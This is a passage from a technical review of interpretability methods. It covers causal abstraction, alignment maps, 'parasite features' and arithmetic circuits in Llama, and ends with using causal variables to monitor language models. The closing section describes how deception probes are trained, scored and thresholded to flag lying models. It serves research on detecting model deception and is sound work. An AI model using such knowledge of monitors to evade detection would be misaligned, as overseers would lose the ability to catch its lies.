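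This is a good reason to keep using dictionaries. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026), which develops such dictionaries, acknowledges that supervised methods locate causal variables better and gives discovery as the reason to use SAEs. But a readable feature only suggests a hypothesis. Even with labels to guide it, MIB's mask often failed to build a good swap from SAE features, so a feature's description is weak evidence that swapping the feature will change only the concept described. A researcher who finds a promising description can turn it into a causal variable and test it with DAS.

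That works only if the dictionary contains something close to the right concept, and Leask and colleagues found that smaller dictionaries lack some features that larger ones have. Finding one useful concept in the dictionary doesn't show how many others are missing from it.

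## Untrained networks: alignment maps that fit any algorithm

The organisers of the BlackboxNLP competition warned that a very flexible map can compute a variable the model doesn't have. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network fits every algorithm that solves its task if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and reached an IIA of 100%.

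### The theorem and its assumptions

With any invertible alignment map φ in place of the rotation that DAS learns, the swap becomes

h' = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ∘ φ(h_base) + m ∘ φ(h_source))

where m is 1 for the coordinates assigned to the causal variable and 0 for the rest. Sutter and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some choice of φ at each layer makes every such swap give the answer the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

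1. It must be possible to list the inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. Text qualifies, since every text is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights meet this condition with probability 1, ignoring the rounding of numbers in a computer.
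3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the rest of the network give it. The vector doesn't have to come from a real input.
4. The network is large enough to give each causal variable its own coordinate, in the right order of layers, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The third assumption can fail in language models whose final layer has too few dimensions to make every token the top choice, but this seems rare. The fifth is necessary because, without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its usual answer. None of the five assumptions is about how the network computes its answers.

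### Building the map

The proof constructs φ much like a lookup table. For the two-neuron AND network from earlier, we can number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and have φ send the activation vector for input n to the pair (n, n). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so either one is enough to determine any variable.

An odd algorithm for AND uses a variable E that is true if the two inputs are equal. It answers "true" if E is true and the first input is 1, which is correct in all four cases. We assign E to the first coordinate and use (1, 0), which is number 3, as the base and (0, 0), which is number 1, as the source. The algorithm then predicts "true", because E is true for the source and the base's first input is 1.

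The swap produces the pair (1, 3). No input produces this pair naturally, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. Any unused activation vector that the network classifies as "true" will work, such as h = (1, 1), where the output O is 0.2. Doing the same for the other 11 mixed pairs gives an IIA of 100%. The remaining points of the plane can go anywhere that keeps φ invertible.

The network's original algorithm, whose variable copies the first input, predicts "false" for the same swap. A second map, which sends (1, 3) to a vector with O below zero, fits that algorithm equally well. If we use a rotation instead, O never rises above about −0.45 for this pair, whichever direction we swap, so the network never outputs "true" and standard DAS would reject E.

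The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, φ can give each natural activation vector a unique value in every coordinate. After a swap, the variables' coordinates identify the source inputs and the spare coordinates identify the base input, which together determine the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, and because networks are continuous, a region of activation vectors produces that answer, so φ⁻¹ can always map the swapped coordinates to an unused vector in that region. The map therefore computes the algorithm's answer, and the network only has to convert the chosen vector into an output.

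### Scores from networks that can't do the task

Even if such a map exists, gradient descent might not find it. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of alignment map: one that leaves the neurons' own axes in place, rotations, and reversible neural networks. Each layer of a reversible network can be undone exactly, and adding or widening layers makes the map more flexible.

Their first test repeated the equality task from the original DAS paper, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations as the alignment map, the IIA for the two equality relations fell sharply in the third layer, much as in the original study. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. A flexible enough map therefore removes the drop that had seemed to show where the network combines the two relations.

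The most flexible map also scored over 80% on the same network before any training, where chance is about 50%. Simpler maps gradually scored higher as training went on.

All three kinds of map failed on one algorithm, whose variable was the identity of the first object. IIA stayed near 50%, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the layer probably did contain the information. The reversible network scored over 99% on its training data when trained on 1,000 examples, but below 55% when trained on 1.28 million, so it was evidently too small to memorise the map that the proof describes.

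A larger test used the names task from GPT-2 on four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The only causal variable was the position of the repeated name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but all four reached 100% IIA when their weights were still random. This is possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, in which the map can set the vector that later layers receive.

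Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The researchers repeated the comparison on five versions of the model with different random seeds. The eight-layer map failed on one of them, probably because the map had trained poorly.

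These experiments don't show whether the trained networks use the proposed algorithms. In another test, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it into the network, using the interchange intervention training described earlier. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter states whether two objects are equal. One algorithm first works out the values of "A and B" and "B and C", while the other first works out the values of B and "A or C".

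The table gives approximate IIA in the second layer, where they had built in the algorithm's variables.

| Algorithm built into the network | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | Rotation | 100% | 75% |
| "A and B", "B and C" | Reversible network | 100% | nearly 100% |
| B, "A or C" | Rotation | 100% | 65% |
| B, "A or C" | Reversible network | 100% | 100% |

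The scores separate the true algorithm from the false one with rotations but not with the flexible map, although both networks had learned the task almost perfectly.

### The dilemma

Limiting φ to rotations blocks the construction in the proof, but it assumes that networks store their variables in linear subspaces. When this assumption is false, as in the recurrent networks with "onion" representations, DAS can miss a variable that the network uses. If φ is flexible, however, a high score may come from the map instead of the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

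Researchers had the same argument about probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute a concept itself, but a weak one may miss a concept that is present. They proposed several ways to account for a probe's complexity but never settled on one.

It is hard to know how many causal variables researchers miss by using only linear maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. But as they point out, most studies of language models assume linearity from the start, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that linear maps are enough.

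### Which maps count as evidence

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that, on a loose enough definition, a physical system implements almost any computation. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. If every map is allowed, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm that solves its task. They find this acceptable because the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms.

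They think such a map may lack explanatory value. A good explanation should predict what a system does in cases that weren't used to find it. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of facial expressions, and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one matching. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down. A map tailored to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

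An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. In their main test on the names task, the untrained 410-million-parameter model scored perfectly, but only the test sentences were new, not the names in them. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for this model, so its perfect score had depended on familiar names. For the trained model, the flexible map was still perfect and rotations still did reasonably well.

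Testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal a false explanation, though. In the equality task and the "A and B" task, every object is a random vector, so the test objects were also new to the map. The flexible maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks and nearly 100% for the wrong algorithm. Presumably they had learned a general way to compare objects, which works equally well on new ones. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning the maps guaranteed by the theorem, but this seems true only of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity.

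Changing the kind of input is a harder test, and the random model's alignment in the Alpaca study failed it. Sutter and colleagues did not try comparable changes on their equality tasks, so it is unclear whether the maps for the wrong algorithms would still work under them.

Researchers could also penalize complexity by reporting IIA for maps of increasing power and preferring explanations that need only a simple one. The results from Pythia fit this idea, since simpler maps were enough as the model learned the task. But nobody knows how much an extra layer should raise IIA to justify the added complexity, and any penalty counts against a variable that really is stored non-linearly. Simple maps can also give misleading scores. In Pythia, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves. A linear map can also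 score well by combining unrelated directions.

### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same problem, and lists methods that give plausible explanations of random networks. For example, a probe on BERT with random weights predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

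The paper's basic remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and check whether the real network gives a clearly stronger result. The eight-layer map on the names task would fail this test, because it scored about 100% whether or not the network had been trained. The explanation of the trained model could still be true, but the score is no evidence for it.

A false explanation can pass the untrained-network control. In the task with two known algorithms, flexible maps often scored above 80% on untrained networks but close to 100% for the wrong algorithm on trained ones, perhaps because training makes the relevant information easier to use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained copy. A network trained to solve the same task with a different algorithm would be an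 even stricter comparison, when researchers can make one.

Statistical controls also can't help when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), who found that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different subspaces of it. They found these incompatible explanations in toy models, including random ones.

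*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. Underspecification means the observations are too limited to choose between explanations, and restricting which explanations are allowed helps. Overdetermination means the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, and intervening on them more selectively helps. Collecting more data of the same kind solves neither problem.

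### Systems with a known explanation

Tests of explanations are easier to judge on systems that people already understand. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems, including a gas simulated particle by particle, a population of predators and prey, the MOS 6502 computer chip, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote a valid high-level explanation and the map that connects it to the details, then made invalid versions. They used these to compare more than thirty metrics. Metrics based on causal abstraction most reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, while explanations that predicted ordinary behaviour well were often wrong.

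They also built six small experiments in which the flaw doesn't show up in ordinary behaviour, or appears only under particular interventions. IIA detected the flaw in two of the six. One weakness of IIA is that it checks only the final output, so it can miss an error in an intermediate variable.

Their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. It turns the definition of causal abstraction into a measurement. In the notation of the AND example, the error for one input and one intervention is

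D(τ(L_{I←i}(x)), H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x)))

where D measures how far the detailed system's translated result is from that of the high-level causal model. An exact abstraction makes this zero every time. CAE is the average over a sample of inputs and interventions. Some of those interventions also disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, and the error rises if the disturbance affects the result. Without this extra step, CAE missed two of the six flaws, one of them a hidden common cause.

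About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations. The number needed grows in proportion to how rare the flaw is. For instance, if a flaw affects one intervention in a hundred, it takes about 300 random interventions to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

None of the ten systems is a trained neural network. In a trained network, random disturbances could activate hidden pathways. Something similar happened in one of the six experiments, where the disturbances sometimes raised the error of the valid explanation too. CAE also takes the map τ as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a map contrived to be complex enough could still pass, so a low error is convincing only if we have an independent reason to trust the map.

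## Carrying the one in addition: linear maps that join unrelated directions

Allowing only linear alignment maps blocks the lookup-table construction that lets a flexible map fit any algorithm, but it doesn't block every false explanation, as an example from addition shows. To add 27 and 64 on paper, people add the 7 and the 4, write down 1, carry 1 into the tens column and get 91. If a language model does something similar, its activations should contain a causal variable for the carry, which is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9.

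### A variable that rotations don't find

Mueller and colleagues included the carry as a variable in MIB. In their causal model, the ones digits determine both the last digit of the answer and the carry, and the carry and the two tens digits determine the remaining digits. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the base's answer from 91 to 81.

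The table gives the mean IIA over all layers, with the best layer in brackets. DAS could use 16 dimensions, and the tests used only sums the models got right.

| What the swap uses | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Masked neurons | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Masked principal components | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Masked SAE features | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Full vector | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

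Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as chance-level and the Llama results as faint signs of success. They suspect the results differ because Llama's tokenizer keeps a two-digit number as one token, whereas Gemma-2's splits it into digits.

Even the faint signs may be misleading. Half of MIB's pairs are random, and the other half change the carry but keep the tens digits of the inputs. In one pair of the second kind, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Swapping the carry should change the answer from 92 to 82, but 82 is also the source's answer, so a swap that copied the whole answer, or just its tens digit, would count as correct. On the random pairs, copying the answer almost always fails, but a swap with no effect is right about half the time because the two inputs often have the same carry. Over all pairs, a swap with no effect would therefore score about 25%,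 and one that copies the answer could reach about 50%.

Mueller and colleagues looked at the two halves separately. On the pairs that keep the tens digits, DAS seemed to find the carry at Llama's last token in the middle layers, but on random pairs it failed completely. They conclude that the subspace probably held the tens digit of the answer.

These models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Mueller and colleagues hoped that more complex features would do better. The first attempt used the version of DAS with a tanh function, which had improved the city scores. Arad and colleagues report that it got 53% on average and 65% at best in Llama, almost exactly the same as standard DAS.

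### Reading along one direction and writing along another

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues did get control of the carry, with a map that is still linear but slightly more flexible than a rotation. To see what the extra flexibility allows, let the alignment map be any invertible matrix Φ, and copy only the first coordinate of Φh from source to base. Changing the first coordinate by some amount and then applying Φ⁻¹ moves the vector along the first column of Φ⁻¹. The swap is therefore

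h' = h_base + (w · (h_source − h_base)) u

where w is the first row of Φ and u is the first column of Φ⁻¹. The swap reads the difference between the two inputs along w and writes it along u. Because ΦΦ⁻¹ is the identity matrix, w · u = 1, but the two directions can otherwise differ. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so for a rotation u = w, and the swap has to read and write along the same line.

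A faithful swap of a concept may have to read along one direction and write along another, which no rotation can do. Suppose a network writes one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), which are not at right angles. Reading the first concept along (1, 0) would also pick up some of the second. Reading along w = (1, −0.75) avoids this, because w is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), and it still picks up the first concept at full strength, because w · (1, 0) = 1. A faithful swap of the first concept must therefore read along w and write along (1, 0).

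The same freedom lets a map join two directions that have nothing to do with each other. Let the source activation be (1, 0) and the base (−1, 0). The horizontal axis separates the two inputs, and the vertical axis shifts the network's output. Choose w = (1, 0) and u = (1, a), which satisfies w · u = 1. The swap reads a difference of 2 and gives

h' = (−1, 0) + 2(1, a) = (1, 2a)

The horizontal value now matches the source's, as it should, but the vertical value has changed by 2a (10 when a = 5), although both inputs had 0 there. Since a can be any number, the analyst can make the effect on the output as large as they like. A rotation could move at most half of the difference, here 1, into the vertical direction, as in the dispute over GPT-2's names.

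The extra movement comes from holding one of the map's coordinates fixed. One suitable Φ has the rows (1, 0) and (−a, 1), so its second coordinate is the vertical value minus a times the horizontal value. If the horizontal value rises by 2, the vertical value must rise by 2a to keep this second coordinate the same.

Sutter and colleagues use "parasite feature" for an apparent causal variable that a map creates by joining a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The network may normally use both directions, unlike in the null-space illusion. For instance, a direction for the gender of a sentence's subject helps a model choose between "he" and "she".

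### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions under three conditions:

1. One direction steers the output. Activations far enough along it one way give one output, and activations far enough the other way give the other.
2. Another direction separates the inputs, with the two classes on opposite sides of a gap.
3. Inputs of the same class differ little enough along the separating direction, and natural activations stay far enough from the points where steering changes the output.

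The third condition ensures that one map can handle every pair. The gain is the distance moved along the steering direction per unit of difference read. Suppose one class lies below −1 on the separating direction and the other above 1, and members of the same class differ by at most 0.4. Suppose also that natural activations lie between −0.5 and 0.5 on the steering direction, and that the output changes at −2 and 2.

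A swap between classes reads a difference of more than 2 and, in the worst case, has to move the base by 2.5, from −0.5 to 2, so a gain of 1.25 is enough. A swap within a class reads a difference of at most 0.4 and must move the base by less than 1.5, so the gain has to stay below 3.75. Any gain between 1.25 and 3.75 works for every pair, and a general linear map can have any gain.

A rotation can't amplify differences, so the rotation version of the theorem requires much wider gaps. In this example, each class would have to lie beyond 2.5 instead of 1. Variation within each class must also be small along both directions, not just the one that separates the classes. These conditions are strict but can be met, so standard DAS can find parasite features too.

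The conditions don't require the network to connect the two directions. The network does have to solve the task already, as in the theorem about flexible maps, and Llama gets about 99% of these sums right.

### A rule that English doesn't have

Sutter and colleagues tested the idea on a case where the right answer was clear in advance. They invented a grammatical rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, so no method should find a variable that implements it.

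Their map first rotates the activation vector, then stretches the plane of two of the new coordinates by different amounts along two perpendicular axes. The swap copies only the first coordinate. The stretch adds only three numbers to the map (the angle of the axes and the two stretch amounts), but it lets the swap read along one direction and write along another. For comparison, they trained an ordinary rotation that also swaps a single coordinate.

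They trained both maps for Pythia-1b on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. They made the swaps at the last token of the subject. When both subjects had the same gender, the swap only had to leave the verb's probabilities unchanged, since Pythia doesn't follow the rule on its own. The stretched map made gender control the verb in many layers, most strongly in layer 4. The rotation had a weaker and less consistent effect.

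In Qwen2-1.5B, the stretched map at its best layer multiplied the odds of the target verb form over the other form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did slightly better, at about 13 compared with 12. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasite features in that model, but since English has no such rule, it is hard to see what else they could have found.

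Testing on new vocabulary doesn't reveal the problem either. In another experiment, Llama-3.1 8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic control the verdict, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the training, a swap between topics made the target verdict 37 times as likely relative to the other verdict. What the map read did not depend on the adjectives, which are the real evidence for the verdict. Swaps within a topic also had an effect, because the training rewarded the map for strengthening the expected verdict there too.

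### Is the carry a parasite?

It is less obvious that the carry's map joins unrelated directions, because a carry should add ten to the answer, whereas gender has nothing to do with whether a verb is plural. Sutter and colleagues don't fully define "unrelated", but they think two directions usually qualify if they concern separate facts about the training data, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the network responds to the other. The first condition clearly holds for gender and verb number but not for the carry, so the argument that the carry's directions are unrelated rests on experiments. These used the last token in layer 20 of Llama, where the stretched map worked best.

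In the most direct experiment, Sutter and colleagues moved randomly chosen test prompts to points all over the plane in which the swap takes place and recorded how much the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Only movement along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by ten.

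If the plane held a carry variable, moving a prompt with a carry to where prompts without one naturally lie should lower its answer by ten, but this move had no effect. The successful swaps had moved prompts to parts of the plane that neither cluster occupies, much as the toy example ended up at (1, 2a).

For comparison, they made the same map for a rule that English does have, in which the number of the subject determines the number of the verb. In Pythia's layer 2, singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so a single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output. This makes it unlikely that the pattern for the carry is just a result of how the maps are drawn. But the comparison involves only one real variable, in a different model. Each map also varies the activation vector in only two dimensions and holds the rest at the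 base's values, so it can show that this plane doesn't hold the carry, but not that Llama has no carry variable elsewhere. Sutter and colleagues note that a non-linear carry variable could still exist.

They also removed the plane by setting the activation's component in it to zero. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes from the same layer left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. So Llama hardly needs the plane to add, even though the swap controlled the answer through it. The small drop doesn't prove that Llama normally doesn't use the plane, because language models can compensate for a missing component, as Sutter and colleagues point out. This test can't be applied to the gender rule, because Pythia can't follow that rule to begin with.

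In perhaps the most convincing experiment, Sutter and colleagues kept the same inputs and layer but trained the map to make the carry shift the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. No sensible algorithm for addition has a variable that adds 3 when the ones digits sum to more than 9. Yet the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Because the method can make the carry add 3 as easily as 10, its success with 10 is not evidence that Llama itself adds 10 for a carry, though Llama may still do so.

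IIA can't make these distinctions because it depends only on the final answer. When Muratore and Mathis applied their method to the carry, they listed two possible answers for each sum, one with the carry and one without. A parasite feature could switch the model's answer between the two perfectly.

### What Llama does instead

A failed search provides little evidence about how Llama adds. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) study the same model more directly in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They first asked whether Llama answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by moving around a 12-month circle. They found that it first computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and only later turns 14 into February.

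They used DAS to follow three quantities at the last token: the starting value (a month, day or hour), the number to add, and the result. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap each of the two inputs separately with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and they could now swap the result. The change happened at a similar point for ordinary sums, which suggests that this MLP does the adding in every case.

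Swaps between tasks are a stronger test, because DAS had learned each task's subspace separately. Copying the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should give February, and such swaps succeeded about as often as Llama answers the month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they succeeded at least 40% of the time. Copying in the other direction, from a month question into a sum, made Llama output the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never output a month. Sums of 3 and 15 remained distinct, even though both correspond to March. When Llama had answered a month question wrongly, the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

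A network doesn't need a carry variable if it stores the sum in the form that Feucht and colleagues found. They trained probes to recover sine and cosine waves of the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each pair of waves gives a number's position on a circle, and adding the period to the number moves it once around the circle. For 27 + 64, the positions on the circle with period 10 are seven tenths and four tenths of a turn. They add up to eleven tenths, which is the same position as one tenth, so the last digit is 1. On the circle with period 100, the positions are 27 and 64 hundredths of a turn, which add up to 91 hundredths. This total already includes the ten carried from 7 + 4, so no separate part of the network has to represent the carry.

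The largest circle would be enough in principle, but the smaller ones make the result more precise. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that handle odd and even numbers, some of the probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring ones.

They traced this work to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. They picked neurons whose outputs lie largely in the subspace that DAS had found for the sum. The neurons fall into groups, each of which responds to the sum at a particular period and writes to the circle with that period. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers, so the set probably lacks some neurons for the longer periods. Switching off the 28 neurons had a far larger effect than removing the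 plane Sutter and colleagues found, but the two experiments removed different things from different layers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Feucht and colleagues could also set the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours by moving activations along the circles their probes had learned from ordinary addition. They had to make the circles ten times their natural size to get reliable results. This is weaker evidence than the swaps and ablations, because such large changes may push activations well outside their natural range.

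The study didn't test for a carry variable, so it doesn't rule one out. It also covers only one model and doesn't explain how Llama turns the sum into its final answer. But its results fit the timing of the parasite feature. Llama has computed the sum by the end of layer 18, so a map in layer 20 could shift the result without changing the steps that produced it. Neither paper explains how the stretched map shifted answers by writing along a single direction. This is puzzling because moving a number around a circle by a fixed amount takes a step in a different direction from each starting point.

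### Checks for a claimed variable

A high IIA for a linear map is now only the start of a case. Someone who claims to have found a variable such as the carry should also be able to answer these questions:

1. Do the swaps work on pairs where copying the source's answer would be wrong? Scores for pairs that should change and pairs that shouldn't belong in separate columns, since the average can hide a complete failure on one kind.
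2. Does the same method fail on absurd targets? If a map of equal flexibility can make the carry add 3, or make gender control a verb, its success on the real hypothesis counts for little.
3. How far apart are the directions for reading and writing? Their cosine similarity is 1/(‖w‖‖u‖), which is 1 for a rotation and about 0.2 in the toy example with a = 5. A low value isn't proof of a parasite, because concepts that are not at right angles also need two directions, but it calls for an explanation.
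4. Does the effect survive when the swap replaces the whole plane that contains both directions? The stretch then cancels out, and the base gets exactly the source's position in the plane. In the toy example, that position is (1, 0), and the output doesn't change.
5. Does removing the subspace damage the behaviour more than removing random subspaces of the same size? If it doesn't, can the researcher show that other components are compensating?
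6. Which components write the variable, and which ones read it? The 28 neurons answer the first half of this question for Llama's sums. The carry has no such evidence on either side.

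## Wrong answers and deception: monitoring a known variable

A causal variable that passes such checks can be useful for monitoring as well as explanation. If a network relies on the variable to solve a task, an unusual value may be a sign that the answer is wrong. A monitor could check for unusual values even if no one understands the rest of the network.

Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this idea mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They gave the model familiar tasks in unfamiliar forms and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct. Other researchers have tried to detect deception, mostly with probes and without any swaps.

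### Two ways to predict a wrong answer

Both of Huang and colleagues' methods start from a "verified set" of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly. DAS uses these inputs to find the subspace that carries a causal variable. The first method, counterfactual simulation, then checks a new input as follows:

1. The model runs on the new input and gives an answer.
2. A program copies the contents of the subspace from this run into a run on a verified input.
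3. The high-level causal model predicts what the verified run should now output.
4. The program repeats the swap with many verified inputs. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

In the names task, a verified sentence mentions Anna and then Tom, and says that Tom gave away a book, so the answer is "Anna". A new sentence contains two Chinese names, and the model answers with the second one. If the usual position signal produced that answer, copying the signal into the model's run on the verified sentence should change the output from "Anna" to the second name, "Tom". The score is the fraction of such swaps that work, so 19 out of 20 gives 0.95. If only 11 work, something else probably produced the answer, and the method predicts a mistake.

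In effect, the score estimates how probable the answer Y is given the variable V alone. It does this by averaging over B, which is everything in the run outside the subspace:

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace. Its score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A score of 98% for "second name" is reassuring, while 55% suggests that the subspace doesn't clearly encode one value. Value probing needs no extra runs of the model, whereas counterfactual simulation needs one for every swap. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when mistakes are rare.

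Counterfactual simulation can miss wrong answers to factual questions, because the prediction in step 3 comes from the model's own answer. If Llama had stored the wrong country for a city, every swap would carry over the same wrong country and the score would be perfect. The method detects answers that the model produces in an unusual way, which are often but not always wrong.

### What held up on unfamiliar inputs

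Huang and colleagues used five tasks. Three appeared in earlier sections: the names task, the price task and the task about which country a city is in. The fourth was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In the fifth, the system prompt told Llama to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, and the user asked which book a passage came from. Llama was correct if it kept up the pretence, and the causal variable was whether to refuse.

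They changed each task in two ways that left its solution the same, for example by adding typos or using another currency. The changes lowered Llama's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

The baselines were Llama's confidence (the probability it gave to its own output) and a linear probe trained at the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe at the site of the causal variable. The table shows the AUC for seven of the ten changes, using the best of four variants for confidence. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

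| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Probe at causal site | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | >0.99 |
| Cities, another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cities, one-country examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Exam, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
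| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage grew as the task got harder for Llama. In one version of the city task, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city in a different country. With examples from Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, Llama was right 72% of the time, and the AUC fell to 0.74 for the confidence score but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

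Comparing the two probe columns is the cleanest test of whether causal evidence matters, because the probes had the same labels and design and differed only in whether they read activations at the causal site or the last token. These were the same place in the exam and Harry Potter tasks, so only the price, name and city tasks allow a comparison. In those tasks, the probe at the causal site did better under all six changes to the inputs, by 0.11 on average, although the two probes had tied on the original versions of the price and city tasks.

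One possible explanation is that a direction at the last token tracks how ordinary the wording is, and Llama is usually right when the wording is ordinary. A probe could then use that direction to predict correctness, but the direction would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones once every prompt has an unusual currency. Llama still has to compare the price with the bounds, so a probe that reads this comparison could still predict correctness.

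Some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA, which indicates a causal role, but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables in them easily whether or not its final answer is right, so these variables don't help detect mistakes. The method also needs a decent causal model of the task. The MMLU questions have little in common except their format, and on the original versions Llama's confidence was a slightly better predictor than counterfactual simulation.

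### Deception as the variable

Building a deception monitor starts in much the same way. Researchers name what they want to detect, collect labelled examples, choose where to read the activations and train a classifier. But lies are harder to label than a price, where a program can check whether $3.50 lies between two bounds. Researchers in this field usually define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and they have no direct way to check what it believes.

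Researchers therefore set up situations in which a model lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Three researchers at the UK AI Security Institute re-implemented it, as Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) explain in *Did you lie?* The training examples are short factual statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The statements stop a few words early, and a linear classifier learns to tell from the activations which instruction came first. When the probe monitors a reply, it scores every token and averages the results:

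score = (1/n) Σₜ (w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the activation vector at token t, n is the number of tokens, and w and b are the classifier's learned parameters. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger the alarm.

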